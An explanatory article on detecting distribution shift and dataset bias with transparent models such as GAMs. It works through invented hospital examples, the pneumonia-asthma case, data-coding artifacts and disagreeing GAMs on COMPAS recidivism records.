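# Using transparent models to detect distribution shift and dataset bias

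## Distribution shift, dataset bias and transparent models

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as death within a month, from inputs such as a patient's age and test results. A computer fits the model to training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, and the estimates hold for new cases only to the extent that those cases follow the same statistical pattern. Distribution shift is a difference between the pattern in the training data and the pattern in the new cases. Dataset bias is a systematic error in how the training data represent the population or the relationship that the model should capture.

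Distribution shift and dataset bias are both common in hospital data. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) trace such differences to the mix of patients, scanners and software updates, local treatment habits, and changes in what a diagnosis means. For example, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

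A transparent model lets a person see exactly how its output depends on its inputs, for example through a short list of rules or a set of plots. The hope is that someone who knows the field will notice if the model relies on something peculiar to one hospital's records before the model causes harm. How reasonable that hope is depends on which kind of fault is present.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs x and outcome y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between P(x, y) in the training data and P(x, y) where people use the model. The training data come from the source population, and people use the model on the target population.

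A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome y given the inputs x. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes.

In an invented example, two hospitals each give 1,000 feverish patients a quick blood test for bacterial infection, and slower laboratory work later determines which patients had one. The first hospital is the source. The table gives its counts, followed by those for three different versions of the second hospital.

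| | Infected among recorded positives | Infected among recorded negatives | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 |
| Second hospital, covariate shift | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 280 |
| Second hospital, label shift | 75 of 375 (20%) | 25 of 625 (4%) | 100 |
| Second hospital, concept shift | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 400 |

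A model fitted at the first hospital gives every patient with a positive test a 60% chance of infection and everyone else 20%.

In the covariate-shift version, a nearby clinic takes most of the patients who test positive, so the second hospital has only 200 of them. The model's percentages are still exactly right. Real hospitals also differ in their mix of patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies several examples in eICU, a database of American intensive-care admissions. Hospital 443 has younger patients and more African American patients than average, and hospital 283 has older patients. The experiment uses simulated outcomes, though. With real outcomes, we cannot assume that P(y | x) stays the same when the patients change.

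In the label-shift version, infection is rarer in the second town, but the test still comes out positive for three quarters of infected patients and a third of uninfected ones. A positive result now means a 20% chance of infection, while the model still predicts 60%. Anyone who knows the new infection rate can correct the model's predictions with Bayes' rule. The odds of infection before testing were 400 to 600 at the first hospital and are 100 to 900 at the second, which is one sixth as large. Dividing the model's odds by six turns 60% into 20% and 20% into 4%. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, recommend this correction for label shift because it doesn't require building a new model.

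In the concept-shift version, the second hospital's laboratory enters a positive result as 0 and a negative one as 1, the opposite of the first hospital's convention. Because exactly half the patients test positive, both hospitals record 500 of each. The inputs match, and so does the total number of infections, but the relationship between them has reversed, so the model gives its high estimates to the wrong half of the patients. No comparison of the recorded test results alone can detect this. Detecting it requires matching each patient's result to their outcome. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift* makes the same point with pictures of cats and dogs. If the pictures stay the same and every label flips, an algorithm cannot distinguish this from no change.

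P(y | x) can also change without any coding errors. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

Missing outcomes are a problem even when the inputs differ. Suppose the second hospital reports 375 positive tests and nothing else. If the cause is covariate shift, the first hospital's percentages still apply and about 350 patients have an infection, whereas under label shift the number is 100. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general result that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the data arose.

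The terms in the table overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that label shift can also change P(y | x), as it does in the table. On the broad definition, the label-shift row is therefore also a concept shift, though a mild one with a known correction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires P(x) to stay the same in problems where the inputs cause the outcome. They also thought that P(x) and P(y | x) rarely change together, and considered such cases impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues, writing about healthcare fourteen years later, judged that mixed shifts are more common than pure ones.

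The limited evidence on frequency suggests that changes in P(y | x) deserve the most worry, at least in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in census and traffic data where a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87% of the pairs, changes in P(y | x) accounted for over half the loss. They suspect that missing variables are the reason. A model that predicted income from Californian census records was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When they added a census variable for English proficiency, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. A relationship may therefore look unstable only because the data omit a variable that would explain the difference.

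### Bias without a shift

All of these failures come from a mismatch between two populations. A model can also do harm when the populations match perfectly.

Suppose the outcome in the invented example is death instead of infection, and both hospitals rush every patient with a positive test into intensive care. At each hospital, 25 of the 500 positive patients and 50 of the 500 negative patients die. The joint distributions are the same, so by definition there is no shift. A model from the first hospital correctly predicts a 5% risk of death after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, and it is equally accurate at the second. Then an administrator uses it to decide who can safely go home. The patients with positive tests look safer because the data reflect their risk with intensive care, but the administrator needs to know their risk without it. If those patients go home untreated,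 more of them will die, and using the model will have changed P(y | x).

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) recounts a well-known real example of this from pneumonia records, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively.

The way patients are selected can also bias a dataset. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans, whose dataset consisted of smokers with no recent medical problems such as pneumonia. The winning model might well mistake some other disease for cancer in a more ordinary patient. More scans from the same source would not have helped, since they would also have excluded patients with such problems.

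The biased relationship often involves a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection to it elsewhere. Dermatologists draw ink marks around moles that worry them, and Butler and colleagues explain that an image model can learn to associate the ink with cancer and then fail at a clinic with different marking habits. They also sketch a case about donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription is strong evidence that severe dementia is close if the clinic prescribes the drug late, but much weaker evidence if the clinic prescribes it at the first symptoms. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) point out in *DNAMite* that a visit from a priest can correlate strongly with death, but many healthcare systems may not record such visits.

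Spurious features involve both dataset bias and distribution shift. The spurious relationship is already in the training data, but it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy until the model is used somewhere the relationship doesn't hold. Comparing the source and target data may then expose it. If the target data contain the same relationship, as in the intensive-care example, the comparison will show no difference even though the bias is still there.

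### External validation and AUC

The usual safeguard is external validation, in which researchers test the model on labelled data from a place or time that supplied none of its training data. They commonly report the AUC (also AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

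The invented model has an AUC of 0.71 at the first hospital. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays at 0.71 in the label-shift version of the second hospital, even though the percentages are three to five times too high. In the covariate-shift version it falls to 0.66, although every percentage is correct. AUC identifies the problem only in the reversed-coding version, where it is 0.29. A drop in AUC is therefore poor evidence about what kind of shift has happened, and a shift can happen without any drop.

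*TWICE* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for intensive-care patients, reports a typical drop in performance on outside data. The model's mean AUC over 17 prediction tasks was 0.830 on test patients from its home site, but 0.737 and 0.763 on two outside databases. A strong conventional model's mean AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734. Because both models' scores fell so much, the paper attributes most of the drop to differences between the databases. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't identify which differences were responsible.

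External validation also misses any bias that the two places share. Dockès and colleagues call it a useful check but "no silver bullet", because if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, independently collected datasets will all have the same distortion. In the intensive-care example, the dangerous model would have passed validation at the second hospital.

### Transparent and opaque models

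The remaining option is to examine the relationship itself. Van Ness and colleagues call a model "glass-box", or transparent, if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. Transparency is partly a matter of degree. Sankaran observes that a linear model with many coefficients becomes unwieldy, and that a deep decision tree takes time to work through. Opaque models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complex for anyone to read directly.

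Many of the transparent models in this field are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fp(xp)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The constant b0 is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution to the prediction at each of its values. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions are added. For yes-or-no outcomes that scale is usually log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41 and 20% has −1.39. Any sum of log-odds converts back to a valid probability, whereas a sum of probabilities could exceed 100%.

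The first hospital's infection model has one input, the test result, and a baseline of −0.49. Its shape function adds 0.90 for a positive test and subtracts 0.90 for a negative one. For a patient who tests positive, the sum is 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 60%. By convention, the two contributions average zero over the training data. Van Ness and colleagues explain that without a rule like this, one could add 1 to one input's curve and subtract 1 from another's, which would change the plots but not the predictions.

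The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used GAM. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes how it builds the curves with boosted decision trees, cycling through the inputs one at a time in very small steps. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs. In the paper's comparison with four other methods on five datasets, the EBM lost little performance by being readable. It had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on four datasets and trailed by 0.006 on the fifth.

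In the intensive-care example, the shape function goes down for a positive test, so evidence of infection lowers the predicted risk of death. A doctor reading the plot would probably notice this without any data from the second hospital. The reversed coding is harder to detect, because the first hospital's curve correctly goes up for a positive test and nothing in the plot shows that another laboratory codes the result the other way. With outcomes from the second hospital, somebody could fit a second GAM there and find the step reversed. (Under label shift, both log-odds values would fall by the same amount and the step would keep its height.) So a plot from the source hospital alone helps most when the relationship looks wrong to an expert, and much less when it is plausible but holds only at that hospital.

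Opaque models need post hoc explanations, which are computed after training. A common example is the SHAP value, which assigns each input a share of a single prediction by averaging how much the prediction changes when that input is added, over all the orders in which inputs can be added. Van Ness and colleagues object that such methods are inexact, whereas the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) are the model itself.

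None of this makes a transparent model more robust. When Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, a flexible model beat a linear one with or without a shift in age. For intensive-care predictions, however, TU Dresden (2026) reported that simpler interpretable models often transferred better between hospitals than opaque ones. The evidence on robustness is mixed, so the case for using transparent models to detect shift and bias has to rest on what people can find by reading them.

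Four questions apply to each of the real cases. Did the method detect a shift, a biased relationship, or only a loss of accuracy? Was the detection made by a statistical procedure or by an expert reading a plot? Did it require labelled target data, which take at least a year to obtain for an outcome such as death within a year? What did the method miss?

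## Pneumonia deaths: a transparent model shows asthma lowering predicted risk

In 1987 American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia, at a cost of over $3 billion. In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting who would die. The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each patient's record contained 46 inputs, such as age, earlier illnesses, heart rate and blood tests, and also showed whether the patient died in the hospital.

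All of these patients were in a hospital, so the data included no outcomes for patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues knew this and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Sending patients home at random would provide the ideal data, but it would be unethical because some of them would be severely ill.

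One of the eight methods produced if-then rules, and *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how. One program searched the records for combinations of findings that went with survival or death. A second program then picked the set of rules with the lowest total penalty for errors, counting a patient wrongly called low-risk up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. For example, one rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The rule sets averaged about 200 rules, but a person could read any single rule.

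The program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care. Early, aggressive treatment lowered their risk so much that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

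The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgment. None of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care, so a model trained on them can't confirm the explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states it as fact, while *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) says only that researchers suspect it.

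If the doctors were right, the rule is accurate for patients who get the usual care. But a hospital that used the model to decide on admissions would send many people with asthma home without the care that had made them low-risk. This is the same problem as in the previous section's intensive-care example, and tests on other patients who got the usual care couldn't have exposed it. Asthma is a counterexample to the assumption in the 1997 paper.

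### Why the team rejected the neural nets

The project's most accurate models were neural nets. Caruana and colleagues report that on one pneumonia dataset the nets had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. On the 14,199 patients described here, the nets' AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

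The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the nets almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma input, but they rejected the nets because nobody could check them for other such patterns. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a net might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it by hand.

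The transparent model was only modestly less accurate. Cooper and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the roughly 30% that each model rated safest.

### Fitting an additive model with interactions

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same patients using a GAM that also had terms for pairs of inputs. They call it a GA2M, and the EBM is a fast implementation of the same method. The following rough outline of the fitting combines descriptions from Nori and colleagues and Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

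1. The program starts by giving every patient the same prediction. In these data 1,542 patients died, or 10.86%, so the starting log-odds are about −2.1.
2. It computes an error for each patient, which is 0.89 for someone who died and −0.11 for someone who survived. It then fits a shallow decision tree to these errors using a single input, such as age. If patients over 70 died more often than predicted, the tree might split there. The program adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, which rises slightly above 70 and falls slightly below it.
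3. It recomputes the errors, does the same for the next input, and keeps cycling through all the inputs. For the best results Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles and a fraction of 0.01. Because the steps are so small, no input takes all the credit just for coming first. The sum of an input's trees is a staircase-shaped curve, which the computer stores as a lookup table.
4. It repeats the fitting on random resamples of the training patients and averages the curves, a technique called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 resamples. The spread among the resulting curves provides error bars.
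5. It freezes the single-input curves and turns to the errors that remain. The 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, and a quick heuristic called FAST ranks them by how well each pair would account for those errors. Caruana and colleagues kept the top 10, a number they chose by cross-validation, which means testing each option on patients left out of the fitting. The program then boosts trees on those pairs in the same way as before.
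6. It shifts each term so that it averages zero over the training patients, and adjusts the baseline to compensate. Someone can then delete a term without moving the average log-odds.

The pairwise term for age and cancer shows why interactions are useful. Among patients without cancer, the risk of death rises with age. Among patients with cancer, it is highest for the youngest adults, possibly because their cancers date from childhood. A readable heat map can show this pattern, but two separate curves can't, because cancer would have to add the same amount at every age.

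The finished model had 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues fitted it to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (large ensembles of decision trees) | 0.846 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairwise interactions | 0.857 |

These differences are small, but the transparent models did at least as well as the opaque ones here. Most of the advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the finer curves. The logistic regression used age bands and similar categories that medical experts had defined, and when Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the same categories, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

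### Editing the asthma term

The new model also had a negative term for asthma. In a later analysis of the same data, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated that a history of asthma cut the odds of death by 20%, or about −0.22 in log-odds.

A hypothetical patient illustrates how editing the asthma term changes the predicted risk. Suppose the model's baseline is −2.2, the patient's age adds 0.35, asthma subtracts 0.3, and the other terms cancel out. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) turns the total s into a probability.

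| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted, −0.3 | −2.15 | 10% |
| Deleted | −1.85 | 14% |
| Redrawn by an expert as +0.3 | −1.55 | 18% |

We can't determine from the data which of these figures is right for a patient who goes home. Deleting the term gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma, which the doctors would probably consider too low. Making it positive requires somebody to guess its size. An edited model may also score slightly worse on the test patients, since the original term correctly predicts deaths under hospital care.

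Caruana warns that dropping asthma from the data and retraining doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs are correlated with asthma and can absorb its effect. In this dataset, they include wheezing and a count of the patient's diseases, asthma among them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, that hardly anyone else does, and that wheezing has no effect of its own. After retraining without asthma, the model would give wheezing a term of roughly −0.15. Wheezing patients with asthma would keep half of the unwarranted reduction in their predicted risk, and wheezing patients without asthma would now get that smaller reduction too. The fault would also be harder to notice, because a small negative term for wheezing is less surprising than one for asthma.

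The 2022 slides therefore recommend leaving suspect inputs in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then editing out the bias. Editing the asthma term removes the bias only to the extent that the term has captured it. Because the fitting procedure spreads an effect across correlated inputs, some of it may be in the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease, so an editor should check those too.

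Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit a model's curves without writing code. A physician used it on a model, built from the records of 26,564 children, that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether a drug would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip because the model might otherwise fail to flag a sick child with a temperature in that range.

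GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, including for subgroups such as girls, and keeps a log so that others can review or reverse the changes. These are sensible safeguards against careless edits. But it measures accuracy on patients who received the usual care, so the results can't show whether an edit meant to correct for that care is right.

Whether the asthma term needs editing depends on what decision the predictions will inform. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. Caruana points out that the original term makes those predictions more accurate and that editing it would introduce an error. No statistical test of the data can show whether to edit the term, because the data are the same whatever the decision.

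### Other problems in the pneumonia curves

The team's fear of unknown faults was reasonable. In the 2015 model, a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. Lengerich and colleagues report that chest pain reduced the odds by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%, and that these estimates did not depend on the type of model. Caruana says heart disease lowered the predicted risk as well. He believes that the neural nets had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule learner had produced no rules for either, so reading its rules exposed the asthma fault but missed others in the same data.

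Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. For chest pain, another possibility is that the input reflects the current infection more than the patient's medical history. Cooper and colleagues list what appears to be the same input as "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. An odd curve is a reason to investigate, but the first explanation that comes to mind may be wrong.

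The heart-rate curve revealed a different kind of fault. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, as expected, but the curve was flat between about 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range where most healthy people are. The data contained no heart rates in that range because the database stored a 0 for any value that was normal or missing. 91% of patients had a 0.

The model in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) subtracts 0.04 from the log-odds of death for a recorded heart rate of 0 but adds 0.22 for any rate between 38 and 125. This is harmless as long as hospitals keep recording normal rates as 0. At a hospital that enters the actual number, a patient with a normal pulse would get log-odds that are 0.26 too high, which raises the predicted odds of death by about 30%.

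This is the pneumonia case's best example of a plot revealing a possible shift before anyone has data from the target hospital. In the previous section's invented example, the source hospital's curve looked sensible and gave no sign of the reversed laboratory coding. Here the curve had a long stretch with no patients under it. Chen and colleagues write that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. A footnote in Cooper and colleagues explains the coding rule, but the plot made its consequences much easier to see.

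To repair the model, Chen and colleagues lowered the flat stretch to about the level for a recorded 0. Other curves also reflected how doctors order tests. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the model gave them a lower risk, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. At a hospital that tests everyone, that signal would disappear.

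Editing a model's curve cannot fix some data faults. In a set of intensive-care records, Chen and colleagues found that 60% of patients had no measured P/F ratio, which indicates how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient is clearly breathing well. The dataset replaced the missing values with the average of the measured ones, about 323, although healthy lungs score around 1,000. The curve therefore had a deep dip at 323. A patient whose ratio really is 323 has impaired lungs but would get the score of a healthy person. Editing the curve can't correct this because both groups share the same point on it. It is better to give missing values their own code and refit the model.

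Chen and colleagues wrote a program that finds some of these dips automatically by looking for unusually sharp spikes at an input's average value. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in the intensive-care data. More sophisticated methods of filling in missing values spread the healthy patients over a wide range of low P/F ratios. This lowered the predicted risk for many more of the patients with bad lungs and made the problem harder to see in the curve.

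### Round numbers and treatment thresholds

The pneumonia model's age curve is flat up to 50, rises quickly from 66, and levels off at around 90. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86. There is no obvious biological reason for a sudden change at 67, so Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as the cause, since it can change a person's activity and health insurance. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artifact of the model.

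Lengerich and colleagues turned this kind of investigation into a procedure. For each step in a curve, one test compares how well the step and a straight line drawn across it fit the outcomes. If the step fits much better, the jump is probably real. Another test looks for humps, where the risk rises and then falls again. A valley is usually not a sign of a problem, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. A hump suggests that sicker patients are doing better than less sick ones, often because they cross a threshold at which doctors intervene. In the pneumonia data, for example, the risk fell once creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, went above 5 milligrams per deciliter.

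Lengerich and colleagues then applied the method to three intensive-care datasets from one hospital, spanning three decades. In all three, the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150 milliequivalents per liter, although such levels are dangerous. The most recent dataset also recorded treatments, and the use of water and electrolyte replacement rose at about the same sodium level. For creatinine, the risk was highest between 3 and 5, and the use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, increased sharply at 3 and at 6. This evidence is stronger than any for the asthma explanation because it includes treatment records. It still shows only that treatments and risks change together, and they say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies.

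The curves also changed over the decades. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, while one at 80 remained. High blood urea nitrogen became much less dangerous, and the hump in the creatinine curve grew. These look like concept shifts within a single hospital, probably because of better treatment. A model trained on the early data would have become outdated even if the patients had stayed the same. Detecting these shifts required recorded outcomes from each period, whereas the heart-rate problem was visible in the original data alone.

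### Limits of reading the curves

The curves describe correlations. Adding or removing an input and refitting the model can change the curves for correlated inputs. Caruana and colleagues list several possible reasons for a jump like the one at 67, including overfitting, an unmeasured variable and a real effect of retirement, and they say that the model alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. Different methods of fitting a GAM can also produce different curves from the same data, as the recidivism records in the next section show.

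Reading the curves takes time and knowledge of the field. Anyone might question the asthma rule, but the team needed doctors to explain it, and a claim about creatinine would mean little to most people. A doctor could get through 56 plots in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000 terms. In the paper, they discussed only the most important terms for three patients. They also did not measure how often doctors notice a fault that nobody has pointed out to them, but a later experiment with bone-age X-rays addresses this question.

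Even a careful expert would probably miss a treatment effect that shrinks a term without changing its sign. The asthma term stood out because care had more than cancelled the danger, making the term negative. Suppose another illness would add 0.6 to a patient's log-odds of death at home, and hospital care cuts this to 0.3. The term would be positive, as a doctor would expect, so it would attract no attention, but it would still be far too low for deciding whom to send home.

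## Recidivism records: transparent models that disagree about racial bias

The curves in the pneumonia case depend partly on the algorithm that fitted them. If another algorithm had produced a flat line for asthma, a doctor reading the plot would have seen nothing wrong. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared several fitting algorithms on ten datasets and found that equally accurate GAMs can show very different patterns in the same data.

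Their main example uses records on 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The news organization ProPublica used these records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The dataset is also called COMPAS, but the GAMs predict whether defendants reoffended rather than their COMPAS score. The GAMs use six inputs, including race, sex and length of stay in jail.

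| Model | How the algorithm works | AUC | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Adjusts each input's curve in turn | 0.743 | Clear |
| Best-first EBM | Always adjusts the curve that reduces error most | 0.745 | Little or none |
| Spline | Fits smooth curves | 0.743 | Strong |
| FLAM | Penalizes changes in a curve, so it stays flat without good evidence | 0.742 | Present |

The AUCs varied by about 0.015 from one run to the next, so these differences are not meaningful. The models also differ on other inputs. In the spline model, risk grows strongly with length of stay, while in the FLAM model length of stay has no effect.

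A flat race term means that the prediction doesn't change with race when the other inputs stay the same, but it doesn't show that the records are fair. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded outcome is distorted, and no curve in any of these models would reveal it.

### How correlated inputs divide an effect

Suppose that half the defendants in an invented county belong to group A and half to group B. Everyone in group A lives in the north, where 60% reoffend, and everyone in group B lives in the south, where 40% do. On the log-odds scale these rates are +0.41 and −0.41, so the terms of a GAM with a baseline of 0 must add up to those numbers. Here are three ways to do it, with the predictions for the source county and for a target county where both groups live in both places.

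| | Race term (A / B) | Neighborhood term (north / south) | Source: A in north | Source: B in south | Target: A in south | Target: B in north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | +0.41 / −0.41 | 0 / 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Neighborhood model | 0 / 0 | +0.41 / −0.41 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Split model | +0.2 / −0.2 | +0.2 / −0.2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The three models make identical predictions for everyone in the source county, so no accuracy test there can distinguish them, however many records it uses. Yet one model's plots would show a strong racial effect and another's would show none. In the target county, the predictions differ by up to 20 percentage points. Comparing the two counties' inputs would reveal that, unlike in the source county, group A has members in the south of the target county, but only outcomes for these people can show which model is right.

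Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form. Suppose that some function h1 of one input always equals a function h2 of another. Then for any number Δ,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + Δh1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δh2(x2)]

Statisticians call this redundancy concurvity. In the example, h1 is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and h2 is +1 for the north and −1 for the south. A Δ of 0.41 turns the neighborhood model into the race model. Making each curve average zero doesn't help, because all the curves in the table already average zero.

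Real inputs are rarely exact duplicates. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 defendants live in the other group's half of the county, and only neighborhood affects recidivism. The race model is wrong about those ten, but its log loss, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, is only about 0.1% higher than the neighborhood model's. One model is best, but many others are nearly as good. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes inputs that duplicate each other throughout the population from inputs that happen to do so in one sample. More data can resolve the ambiguity only if the duplication is confined to the sample.

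When the data don't determine how to divide an effect between similar inputs, the division depends on the algorithm. An EBM trains in small steps that alternate between inputs, so two near-duplicates each get roughly half of the effect. A best-first algorithm gives most of it to whichever input looks slightly better in the sample. This explains why the best-first EBM could show almost no effect of race while the ordinary EBM showed a clear one. Chang and colleagues don't isolate what made the spline's race effect so strong.

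### Why a model with few inputs can hide a bias

Chang and colleagues argue that sparse models, which rely on few inputs, are dangerous when the aim is to find bias, even though people often prefer them because they are easier to read. If race correlates with zip code, a sparse model can put the racial effect into the zip-code term and leave the race term flat. The predictions still differ by race, but the plot for race doesn't show it.

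The sparsity measure removes all of a fitted model's terms and restores them one at a time, always choosing the term that reduces error most. The score is the normalized area under the curve of remaining error against the number of terms restored, with the initial error set to 100 and the final error to 0. It is near 0 for a model that depends on one or two inputs and near 50 for one that spreads its effects evenly. Averaged over the ten datasets, the EBM scored 20.4 and the best-first version 16.2. On the COMPAS data, however, scores ranged only from 17.0 to 18.3. The spline (17.3) and the best-first EBM (17.0) scored almost the same but gave opposite impressions of race, so a low score is a poor guide to whether a particular effect is hidden.

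Sparsity can also harm small groups directly. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM, its overall loss on the COMPAS data rose by 0.1%, but its loss for Asian defendants rose by 6%. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so that increase adds about 0.02% to the overall loss. An algorithm that selects inputs for the largest overall improvement is likely to omit one that matters mainly to so few people.

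With 31 people, the 6% could easily be due to chance. For the 11 Native American defendants, the best-first model had a lower loss than the ordinary EBM. Better evidence comes from Adult, a dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing race raised the loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. Removing sex raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

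So deleting a sensitive input is a poor way to make a model fair, for much the same reason that deleting the asthma input was a poor way to make the pneumonia model safe.

### Which algorithm to trust

We can't choose between these models by accuracy, so Chang and colleagues tried to measure how faithfully each algorithm reproduces the patterns in the data. The true curves are unknown for real data, so they trained each algorithm on five random halves of the training data, averaged the five models' predictions and measured the error of the average. Averaging cancels much of the random variation between models, and the remaining error comes from noise in the outcomes and from patterns that the algorithm consistently gets wrong. A GAM built with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, did best on this measure.

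They also made datasets whose true curves were known, by fitting a GAM to real data and using it to generate new outcomes for the same inputs. Then they refitted every algorithm and measured how far its curves were from the true ones. Each algorithm tended to do best on outcomes generated by a model of its own kind, so they used five generators and kept each algorithm's worst score, on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38, the spline 35 and the best-first EBM 23. The six datasets in this test did not include COMPAS, so the results don't show which algorithms were right about race in Broward County.

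The paper recommends the EBM and the XGBoost GAM. Both were among the most accurate, and both can follow sudden changes. For example, they captured the dip that filled-in values cause in the P/F curve, while the spline smoothed it over and distorted the curve from 300 to 600. But tree-based models can also produce jumps that aren't real, such as the one they showed at 225 when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth. This is a good reason to test a jump before attributing it to a treatment threshold, as Lengerich and colleagues did.

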